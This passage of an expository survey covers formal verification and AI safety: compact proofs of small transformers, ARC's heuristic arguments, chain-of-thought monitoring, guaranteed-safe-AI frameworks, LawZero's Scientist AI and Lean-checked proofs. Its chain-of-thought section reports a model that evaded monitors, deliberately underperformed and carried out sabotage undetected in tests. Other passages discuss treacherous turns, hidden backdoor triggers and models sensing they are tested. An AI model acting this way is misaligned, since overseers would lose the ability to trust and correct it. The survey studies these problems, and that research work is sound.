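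Another substitute for a hard definition is a second network that acts as a judge. In one group of competition problems, a network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. The property to be proved is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. α,β-CROWN proved this for 8 of 21 problems and refuted it for 12. A proof shows only that the two networks agree. A person looking at the picture might not see a vehicle at that distance. If a judge network scored answers for harmfulness, its mistakes would likewise become part of the specification.

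### Understanding a network to shorten the proof

α,β-CROWN needs no idea of how a network solves its task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether such an idea would help. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average the networks were right for 99.92 per cent of inputs. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to try them all. That is already a proof of the network's accuracy, but a very long one, and it would become impossible with longer inputs.

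Inspecting the weights revealed a simple method. A transformer gives each item in its input a share of attention and combines the items in proportion to those shares. These networks gave a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and mostly copied whatever they attended to. When the input is 12, 35, 60 and 62, 62 receives about 92 per cent of the attention. When it is 61, 61, 61 and 62, the share for 62 falls to about 53 per cent, so inputs with several numbers close to the largest are harder.

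Gross and colleagues used this structure to shorten the proof. Because the network averages the items it attends to, a mix of several smaller numbers can't distort the output more than the worst of them would alone. They therefore only had to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Stronger assumptions about the attention pattern shorten the proof further.

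| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the adjustment for shared terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks were equally accurate in every row, and only the guarantee got weaker. The parts the explanation leaves out are small, but a proof has to assume that their effect is always as damaging as possible.

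The last two rows show how much extra understanding of a network can help. Suppose one part of a network contributes 0 to a score in situation A and 10 in situation B, while another contributes 10 in A and 0 in B. The total is always 10. A short proof that takes the minimum of each part separately gives a lower bound of 0, because it combines the first part's value in A with the second part's value in B. If the researcher knows that the second part depends mainly on the situation, the proof can move that dependence into the first part before taking the minimum, which raises the bound to 10. This kind of adjustment doubled the guaranteed accuracy with almost no extra computation.

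Gross and colleagues also measured how much each proof left unexplained by counting the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour. A proof that tries every input explains nothing, so its count is 64 possible scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion. The proof with three different numbers reduces the count to about 16,000. Across 102 proof strategies, the shorter proofs generally left less unexplained. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that the explanation fitted more closely.

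These results make proofs a useful test of an explanation, and a stricter one than asking whether it sounds convincing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general procedure: a program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's performance. A good explanation lets the program guarantee a high minimum with little computation.

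The main obstacle is the residue left after simplifying a network's weights, which looks like noise. Gross and colleagues simplified four sets of weights separately, with only a small error in each, but had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was many times larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. If an error can at most double in each layer, the bound after 30 layers is about a billion times the original error, even if the errors actually cancel. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, in which case the problem would get worse in deeper networks. Their own networks had one layer and lacked components that ordinary language models use.

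Unlike the guarantee for ACAS Xu, this one is an average over random inputs. A guaranteed accuracy of 95.3 per cent allows failures on nearly one input in twenty, without identifying which ones. The guarantee also requires an exact definition of the right answer, which exists for "the largest number" but not for "a harmless reply".

### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, has been developing a type of argument that does not assume the worst case. Filan (2023) interviewed ARC researcher Mark Xu about the central idea, the presumption of independence. Roughly, it means treating two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise.

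A heuristic argument gives an estimate that further arguments can revise, whereas a proof has to hold whatever anyone adds later. Suppose sensor A is broken with probability 0.01 and sensor B with probability 0.02. If no connection between the failures is known, the best estimate of the probability that both are broken is 0.0002. If someone then points out that ice affects both sensors, the estimate should rise. ARC wants to make the rules for heuristic arguments as precise as the rules of logic.

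This could help with the noise in compact proofs. If 100 errors are each +1 or −1, their sum can be as large as 100. If the errors are independent and either sign is equally likely, the sum is typically about 10 in magnitude. Gross and colleagues suggest that considering the typical case instead of the worst case might solve their problem.

#### Estimating rare failures

ARC has also applied the idea to events too rare to find by testing. Suppose all pairs of readings are equally likely, and someone wants to know how often the sensor network's output, y, exceeds 0.9999. A tester would have to try 100 million pairs, on average, to see it happen once. But someone who knows that y is the difference between the readings can calculate the probability without testing. In the square of possible pairs, the event occupies two small triangles in opposite corners, each with two sides of length 0.0001.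 Their total area is 0.0001², so the probability is one in 100 million.

Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* describes ARC's current goal as predicting the distribution of a network's outputs at least as accurately as sampling can, with a certificate that the method achieves this. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's experiments on rare outputs, reports that methods using the network's internals beat plain sampling. The researchers have since moved to a simpler case, untrained networks with random weights. Their conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that works from the network's structure can estimate it at least as well.

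Random networks are a sensible place to start because the presumption of independence should suit them best. Training creates dependencies between a network's parts, which make the presumption fail. Success on random networks would be encouraging, but the method would still have to find the important dependencies in a trained network.

An estimate also needs a defined event, so researchers again face the problem of defining harm. ARC's idea of mechanistic anomaly detection is partly a way around this problem. Researchers would look for unusual activity inside the network instead of defining bad behaviour. If a network normally reports "the diamond is safe" because it has recognised a diamond, a report with a different internal cause would raise an alarm. Filan describes the hope that this would warn people of a treacherous turn, in which a system that has behaved well starts to behave badly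 once it can succeed.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, questions whether an explanation would include the right things. A network might contain a plan to deceive people that has no effect on its performance in training. An explanation has limited room, so it would have to include this plan while leaving out countless other details that are equally irrelevant to performance, and the critic could not see what would make it do so. A commenter who had returned to ARC replied that ARC had much clearer responses in 2026 than in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting ones. *Returning to ARC*, by the organisation's returning executive director, calls the agenda "an ambitious bet". The description is fair, because the agenda's central principle is still a conjecture and its clearest examples are much simpler than the systems it is meant for.

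### Reading a network without a proof

Interpretability researchers look for patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, trace how one part of a network affects another, and alter internal values to see how the output changes. Most of this research does not attempt a formal guarantee. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the research, lists practical uses such as steering a model's output or removing a fact it has learned. It adds that these methods do not directly address what a system ought to do, and that several explanations may fit the same behaviour.

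For example, y in the sensor network can be described as the absolute difference between the readings or as the larger reading minus the smaller one. This ambiguity is harmless because the two descriptions agree on every input. In the earlier maze example, "reach the exit" and "reach something green" agreed only on the training mazes. A researcher who finds an internal signal that increases near green exits still has to work out which description is right, because the answer affects where the network goes when the exit is white.

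The best way to choose between explanations is to use them to predict something new. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to language models. Its automated system finds unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt, and checks whether the behaviour changes. Suppose a model recommends an expensive hotel, and someone thinks it did so because the user mentioned a honeymoon. If the explanation is right, removing the honeymoon from the prompt should change the recommendation.

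Karvonen and colleagues asked AI agents to predict the results of such experiments. Some agents had only the transcript of the conversation, while others could also use interpretability tools that read the model's internal activity. The tools made no difference to the accuracy of their predictions. This is strong evidence that, at least for this kind of question, a plausible reading of a model's internals need not improve on common sense. It is weaker evidence about deliberate concealment, where the transcript may be misleading and reading the internals could help more. Better tools, or agents that used them more skillfully, might also have improved the predictions.

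Researchers confirmed a one-sentence explanation of the number-comparing transformers on all 151 networks, but the shortest proofs based on it could not guarantee an accuracy close to the real one. Explanations of large language models cover far less of the network, so they are better treated as clues to test than as proof that the network is doing nothing else.

### Written reasoning as evidence

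Current language models often write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This chain of thought is in ordinary language, so people or other AI systems can monitor it for signs of trouble without analysing the model's weights. In a 2025 paper, researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere described this monitoring as a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

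Written reasoning is useful evidence when a model needs it to solve the problem. Someone multiplying large numbers on paper usually has to write down the intermediate results, and a reader can follow them. But the text is also an output of the network, and nothing guarantees that it includes every consideration that affected the answer. A model that can solve a task without writing anything down can omit any part of its reasoning, so as models get better at working this way, the absence of problems in the text becomes weaker evidence that there are none.

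OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and inferred that it may evade monitoring mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

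These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they show what the model can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned overall than its predecessor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

The two findings are hard to separate if the flags depend on reading the model's reasoning. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 tasks and a monitor flags 80 of them. If the next model misbehaves just as often but the monitor flags only 40, the number of flags falls by half. Missed misbehaviour probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because OpenAI also used other tests of alignment and much misbehaviour is visible in a model's actions. But the possibility is a reason to measure how much a monitor misses before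 treating a drop in flags as an improvement in behaviour.

Muehlhauser asked in 2013 how much transparency comes from a system and how much from the tools for inspecting it. The transparency that written reasoning provides comes largely from the system, so a design change can remove it. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concerns about looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more computation before writing anything. Several experts were less worried about Astra's reasoning than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until people could no longer read any of the steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.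 OpenAI concluded that it needed ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

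## Proving the plan safe and leaving the network opaque, 2023 to 2026

Since nobody can yet prove much about a frontier model's weights, some researchers have proposed checking its actions instead. The network, which can stay opaque, suggests an action, and the surrounding system carries it out only if there is a proof that the action is acceptable.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, made the most ambitious case for this approach. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro had earlier written *The Basic AI Drives*. Their argument relies on checking a proof being far easier than finding one. A 300-line program can check any proof in the formal system Metamath. An AI can therefore write the proofs, as long as it does not write the checker, because no AI, however intelligent, can make a correct checker accept a false theorem.

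They expected AI to make the search for proofs manageable by splitting each proof into parts. If there are two choices at each step, a 40-step proof has about a trillion possible forms, while two separate 20-step proofs have about a million each.

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted machines to enforce the same rule. They proposed chips that would run only proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee had introduced in 1996. Such code comes with a proof that running it will meet a specification. If a terrorist group tried to use AI to design and spread a virus, DNA synthesis machines would not make it without a proof of safety, and drones would not take off to disperse it.

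They did not expect most of this software to contain neural networks. Networks learn well because training can improve their weights in small steps, but a finished network is only one way of running an algorithm. AI systems could write ordinary programs that do the same job, or interpretability tools could extract such programs from trained networks. People could then verify the programs. However, explaining even the tiny number-comparing transformers in the previous section took a lot of work, and nobody has extracted a program that matches a large language model.

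Their subtitle calls this the only path to controllable AGI, or artificial general intelligence. They argued that because a computer has finitely many states, any safety property that cannot be proved can be violated, and a powerful hostile AI may discover how. This holds for the formal description of the computer, but engineers rarely know that no proof exists, only that nobody has found one. A proof also rules out violations only within that description, so an attacker can look for something the description leaves out.

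### World model, specification and verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues turned the idea into a general framework. David Dalrymple worked at the British agency that funds the Safeguarded AI programme, which the next section covers, and his 16 co-authors included Tegmark and Omohundro. They define a guaranteed safe system as one that has a world model, a specification and a verifier as well as the AI. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI, or its output, meets the specification in the world model.

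Suppose an opaque network is driving a car at 10 metres per second towards a parked van 22 metres ahead.

1. According to the world model, the brakes take half a second to act and then reduce the speed by at least 5 metres per second every second. The car travels 5 metres before they act and at most 10 metres afterwards, so it needs 15 metres to stop.
2. The specification requires that the car can always stop before it reaches the van.
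3. The network proposes to keep its speed for one more second. That would take 10 metres, and stopping would take another 15. The total is 25 metres, so the verifier rejects the plan.
4. The network proposes to keep its speed for 0.4 seconds. The total is now 19 metres, so the verifier accepts.

The verifier can check either proposal without an explanation of why the network made it, but it needs the world model because "do not hit the van" concerns an outcome and not just the network's output.

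Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Each of the three columns has its own scale, so the entries in a row are not equally strong.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain hidden assumptions | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Opaque trained simulator | Verdicts of human judges | Improvised tests |
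| 2 | Learned causal models, compared with human ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to state | Tests with randomly varied conditions |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic in which neural networks define some of the terms | Automated search for failures |
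| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules written by AI and audited by people | The same search, using the AI's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would cover every case if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want in any context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
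| 9 | | | Sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. A system can combine world models of different levels, such as a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues also think that a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable network, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

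### The case against relying on tests

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests find real faults, but they argue that finding no faults doesn't give enough assurance for dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A developer can also plant a hidden trigger that cryptography makes very hard to find. People or other AIs trying to break a system may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

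Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The 3/n rule gives a more cautious limit of three per million miles. Either figure could stop holding if human drivers got used to the vehicles and drove more aggressively around them.

The AI may also recognise that it is being tested. Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi and colleagues at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, altered the internal activity of language models while the models read one sentence of a text, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models, with 8 to 32 billion weights, often answered perfectly. One of the alterations imitated dropout, a training technique that switches off units at random. A model might therefore be able to tell from its own internal activity that it is in training, whatever text it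 is reading. Realistic test questions may not be enough to disguise a test, though the experiment does not show that any model uses this ability to deceive its testers.

### A certificate for a random process

Most world models involve probabilities, unlike the braking example. Suppose a number measures how far a process has drifted from normal. It starts at 1, and each step moves it up or down by 1 with equal chance. The process ends safely if the number reaches 0 and fails if it reaches 100.

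A certificate can limit the probability of failure without any simulation. Here it is the function V(x) = x/100.

1. V is never negative. It is 0.01 at the start and 1 at the point of failure.
2. From any x between 1 and 99, the average value of V after the next step is ½ × (x + 1)/100 + ½ × (x − 1)/100 = x/100. So V does not rise on average.
3. After any number of steps, the average value of V is therefore at most 0.01.
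4. If the probability of having failed by then is p, the failed cases alone contribute p × 1 to that average. So p is at most 0.01.

The process therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever failing. Finding a function like V can be difficult, but anyone can check these four lines, so the proof meets the standard for level 10.

Now suppose that the true probability of an upward step is 51 per cent. With r = 0.49/0.51, the standard formula for the risk of failure gives

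(1 − r) / (1 − r¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.04

The real risk is 4 per cent, four times the guaranteed limit. The proof is still valid for the modelled process, but line 2 is false for the real process, where V rises by an average of 0.0002 per step.

A wider safety margin hardly reduces the real risk. If failure occurred at 1,000 instead of 100, the same kind of certificate would give an upper bound of 0.1 per cent, but the real risk would fall only from 3.99 to 3.92 per cent, because a process that drifts upwards and avoids 0 early on will almost certainly reach any level eventually. The error is also hard to detect. In a record of 10,000 steps, the share of upward steps typically varies by half a percentage point by chance, so 51 per cent would be only weak evidence that the model was wrong.

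### Modelling the physical world

The main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) is this gap between model and reality. Engineers used a formal verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool showed that design faults would not make the software fail. It did not guarantee a safe landing, or even rule out a failure caused by a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to about 40 per cent.

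Dickson expects guarantees to cover, at best, rough approximations of the world over short periods. Even an accurate model needs data about the starting conditions. Google scientists mapped a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain at the same detail would take 1.4 million petabytes. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but doubts it will help enough with models. Human experts have spent millions of hours on the modelling problems, and an AI of merely human ability might not change much.

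*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipates much of this. One of its answers is to make the model deliberately pessimistic. In the random process, designers who are unsure that the probability of an upward step is 50 per cent could allow for any value up to 52 per cent. A different certificate then proves that the risk is at most 7.7 per cent. This guarantee is much weaker than 1 per cent, but it is true of the real process and holds even if the probability varies from step to step.

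The same method can deal with people, whose behaviour nobody can predict accurately. The world model lists everything a person might do, and the verifier accepts a plan only if it is safe in every case. Suppose that a pedestrian, instead of a parked van, is 22 metres in front of the car and could walk towards it at up to 2 metres per second. If the car keeps its speed for 0.4 seconds before braking, it needs 19 metres and 2.9 seconds to stop. The pedestrian could cover 5.8 metres in that time, so the verifier rejects the plan. If the car brakes at once, it needs 15 metres and 2.5 seconds, and the pedestrian could cover 5 metres, which leaves 2 metres between them. Here the car only has to brake 0.4 seconds sooner to be safe, but in a crowded street a car that allowed for everything people might do could hardly move.

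Designers can also state how uncertain they are about the model. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe in the model has at least a (1 − ε)^n probability of being safe in reality over n steps. With an ε of one in 10,000, this is about 90 per cent for 1,000 steps and 99 per cent for 100, so it helps to verify short plans and then verify again. The guarantee still depends partly on testing, because someone has to establish ε. By the 3/n rule, that would take about 30,000 steps without an error, under conditions like those in actual use.

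Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a trustworthy backup if the world model appears to be wrong. Switching off a car's controller on a motorway would be dangerous, so the backup must be able to bring the car to a safe stop. A monitor may still detect a small error too late. When the random process with the 51 per cent chance fails, it does so after about 2,700 steps on average, too few to show reliably that the chance is not 50 per cent. A monitor could instead hand over to a backup when the number reaches 50, whatever caused the drift, but the backup would have to work from that point.

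#### Does a proof need a full simulation?

In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied to Dickson that simulating a system is only one way to prove something about it. His example was a weight on a spring. Its total energy stays constant, so we can prove without calculating its path that if someone pulls it 10 centimetres to one side and lets go, it will never swing further than that. Energy plays the same role here as V does in the random process. Another participant doubted that complex neural networks have any such simple law. Omohundro agreed that their behaviour would be hard to predict in detail, but he wanted only to prove that it stays within limits.

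Like Yudkowsky in 2006, he also stressed that engineers can choose designs that are easy to verify. This point also answers general results about how hard verification is. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports ongoing work proving that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete. That result concerns the hardest cases, as does the similar one for ReLU networks.

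Bridges were Omohundro's main precedent. Engineers have precise rules for building them and know when the rules apply. If AI systems start designing bridges, a proof checker could confirm that each design follows the rules. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the failure rate is now below 0.4 per cent per decade. The improvement supports using theory, but bridge rules also rest on a long record of tests and collapses. No such record exists for AI systems more capable than people, and unlike a river under a bridge, such systems might search for flaws in their safeguards.

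Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That seems right, but the AI's world model might be as opaque as the rest of the system. An attacker also needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a verifier has to cover every plan it approves.

### Specifying harm

Dickson used DNA synthesis to show why harm is difficult to specify. He argued that predicting precisely what a new virus will do to people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, thought that proofs about biological harm would take something like a thousand years of progress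 in microbiology.

A commenter called Dickson's version a straw man, because the proposal was to check narrower questions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does mention machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The specification for such a machine could be a list of forbidden sequences, which would not require simulating a body. But Dickson's criticism does apply to another of the paper's examples, an AI that verifies whether the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence stays below a set limit. The narrow version is feasible much sooner, but it offers no protection against a new virus that is not on the list, which is what people fear an AI might design.

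Software has the same problem even though engineers can describe programs exactly. A participant in the discussion thought it realistic to prove that a program does what its author wants, even under attack. It is far harder to prove that the program never harms anything else. The program might send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. To rule this out, the specification would have to cover every system the program could affect. Misinformation is even harder to rule out, because a genuine photograph can mislead people if someone posts it out of context.

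Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable proxy for harm may stop tracking it once a capable AI optimises for the proxy. They consider requiring a chatbot never to give advice that it believes to be harmful, which would avoid the need for a complete definition of harm. The verifier would then need a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes. They point out that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should do, so theirs is not the only one with this difficulty. This is fair, but a proof can make people trust a poor specification more than they should.

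Good specifications already seem achievable for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in a permitted area or for a limited time, and translations of old programs into safer programming languages. For a translation, the specification is that the new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain kinds of security flaw. Hatfield-Dodds also favoured using AI to write verified software, but did not think it could replace work on AI safety. He thought anyone who built only such tools, and no generally capable AI, could not compete.

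### Whether the proof describes the machine in use

Even with a perfect model and specification, users still need to know that the proof describes the actual machine. Dickson asked how the owner of a DNA synthesiser could be sure that it had no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Someone using a chatbot over the internet would find it even harder to confirm that the company is running the system described in the proof. Dickson concluded that guarantees would require continuous physical inspections, which AI companies would probably resist.

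Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed, as part of an answer, secure chips with sensors that detect tampering and erase the cryptographic keys the machine needs to work. But their paper lists provable tamper detection among the unsolved problems. A sensor for temperature and light, for example, protects only against attacks that change one of those.

The rules can constrain a hostile AI only if it has to use the machines that enforce them. A participant in the discussion pointed out that such an AI could secretly build its own factories and computers. Omohundro called this problem potentially huge. His long-term designs require all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure, so the guarantee would depend on worldwide enforcement as well as mathematics.

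### Scientist AI

If people cannot write an adequate world model or define harm in advance, a network might learn to estimate both. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has developed a design based on this idea. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), he warned that confidently wrong predictions about the harm an action could cause are too dangerous to accept.

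His remedy is to keep every theory that fits the data, weighted by its probability. Suppose one theory has a probability of 90 per cent, and under it an action has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm. A second theory has a probability of 10 per cent, and under it the chance of harm is 20 per cent. An AI that used only the more probable theory would estimate the risk at 0.1 per cent. Using both gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 20, or about 2.1 per cent, which is enough to block the action if the limit is 1 per cent. The method still fails if none of the theories is close to the truth.

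*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and 12 colleagues, named the design Scientist AI. A world model generates causal explanations of the data, including unobserved causes, and an inference machine uses these explanations to estimate probabilities. Neither component has lasting goals. The paper favours expressing the explanations as logical statements, which trained networks would search for.

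Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a network, the Predictor, that receives a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns the probability that it is true. Before training, a program sorts the data into facts, such as verified measurements, and communications, such as climate forecasts. A communication enters the data only as the fact that a certain source made it, and the Predictor has to estimate whether its content is true. This is meant to make the Predictor explain what people write instead of imitating it. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, claimed that such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie.

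A predictor could still make itself accurate by changing the world. A footballer who predicts that his team will lose can make the prediction come true by playing badly. LawZero's training method therefore compares each probability only with a fixed set of data, so a prediction's later effects cannot improve its score. LawZero calls this property consequence-invariance.

The Predictor also acts as its own guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent. Before releasing this answer, the system estimates the chance that the answer would cause harm and compares this with the chance of the same harm without it. The first estimate is 30 per cent, so the system withholds the answer. The designers still have to decide which outcomes count as harmful.

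#### The safety argument of 2026

LawZero published a formal argument for the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the argument shows that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the Predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers. Nothing in training rewards this, and the training objective penalises the inaccurate probabilities it would require. The guarantee covers the training method rather than any particular network or plan.

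Suppose, for example, that the training penalty is squared error, a common choice, and the true chance of harm is 30 per cent. An honest answer has an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If the Predictor gives 5 per cent to get an answer released, the average penalty is 0.3 × 0.95² + 0.7 × 0.05², or about 0.27. Training therefore discourages regular lying. But one such lie in a million answers would raise the overall average by less than 0.0000001, so the argument depends on serious harm requiring many lies. It also depends on honesty carrying over to questions that have no known answers in the training data, including many about catastrophic harm.

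Bengio has also argued that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small part of all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident. This is weak evidence by itself, because good chess programs are also a tiny part of all possible programs, and training finds them by rewarding good chess. The argument therefore depends on the claim that LawZero's method gives no comparable reward for hidden goals.

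LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or more capable agents built on top of the Predictor. The last exclusion matters because customers want agents. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the Predictor needs no reinforcement learning, only a different training objective and different data processing. Robert Wiblin, who hosted the interview, writes in his notes that Bengio believes he can turn the Predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics reply that the approach may be less solid in practice and may arrive too late.

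LawZero's first goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Bengio said in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so LawZero's would have to keep up with those models. He hoped to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems.

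## Neural networks that write machine-checked proofs, 2024 to 2026

Mathematics has become the main testing ground for pairing an opaque neural network with a proof checker. The network searches for a proof, and the checker accepts or rejects it. Mathematics suits this approach because a theorem needs no model of the outside world and no definition of harm, which are the hardest things to supply for a car or a DNA synthesiser.

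Most of this work uses Lean, a programming language in which people and AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with the simple theorem that if x ≥ −1, then x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative. A network might propose a proof of this theorem, which the kernel would then check.

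1. x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)²(x + 1).
2. (x − 1)² is a square, so it is not negative.
3. x + 1 is not negative, because x ≥ −1.
4. The product of two numbers that are not negative is not negative either.

The network has to find the factorisation in line 1, perhaps after many failed attempts, while Lean only has to confirm that the two sides are equal. If the network wrote (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, the product would be x³ + x² − x − 1, and Lean would reject the line. Lean applies the same check whether the author is a mathematician, an error-prone network or a network trained to mislead people.

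An author can still cheat in a few ways. Lean's keyword "sorry" marks a step as unproved so that the author can return to it later. The author can also add a false axiom, such as "1 = 2", and use it to prove anything, or prove an easier theorem under the same name. Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, runs a public contest called the *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, which checks entries automatically with a program called Comparator. Comparator rules out all three tricks by comparing the proved statement with the one in the original problem and allowing only approved axioms.

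### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was the first system of this kind to do well in a major competition. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* describes AlphaProof's four-step training loop.

1. One network translates about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It produces many versions of each, about 80 million statements in all.
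2. A second network tries to prove or disprove each statement by searching through possible steps.
3. Lean checks the result.
4. Each verified proof or disproof becomes training data, so the second network gets better at choosing steps and can attempt harder problems.

The disproofs are useful because translations are often wrong. For example, a problem might ask for a proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n, but be mistranslated with n² + 1 in place of n² + n. The mistranslated statement is false, since 2² + 1 is 5, but the network can still learn from disproving it. A mistranslation does little damage at this stage because Lean checks proofs and disproofs only against the Lean statement.

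The design follows AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Lean's kernel determines whether a proof is valid as clearly as the rules of a game determine who has won. *Alphaproof and the IMO*, a set of slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai, describes a reward of −1 for each step, so a proof of five steps scores better than one of twelve.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof repeats the whole loop on a single problem. It generates variants of the problem, trains on them, and returns to the original. For example, if the problem is to find every function with some property, a variant might be to find only the linear functions with that property. With this method, called test-time reinforcement learning, AlphaProof solved 15 percentage points more problems than with extensive search alone.

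AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry, solved four of the six problems from the July 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal standard. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. *Nature* published the research in November 2025 as *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*.

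Boulay and colleagues point out that people translated the actual competition problems into Lean by hand. This was sensible, because the translating network's first attempt was right only about 60 per cent of the time on typical Olympiad problems, and a wrong translation could have led to a flawless proof of the wrong theorem. Lean checks the steps of a proof but not the translation of the problem. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes AlphaProof's checked proofs as completely free of hallucinations, the confident false statements that language models sometimes make, which is true of the steps but not guaranteed for the translation.

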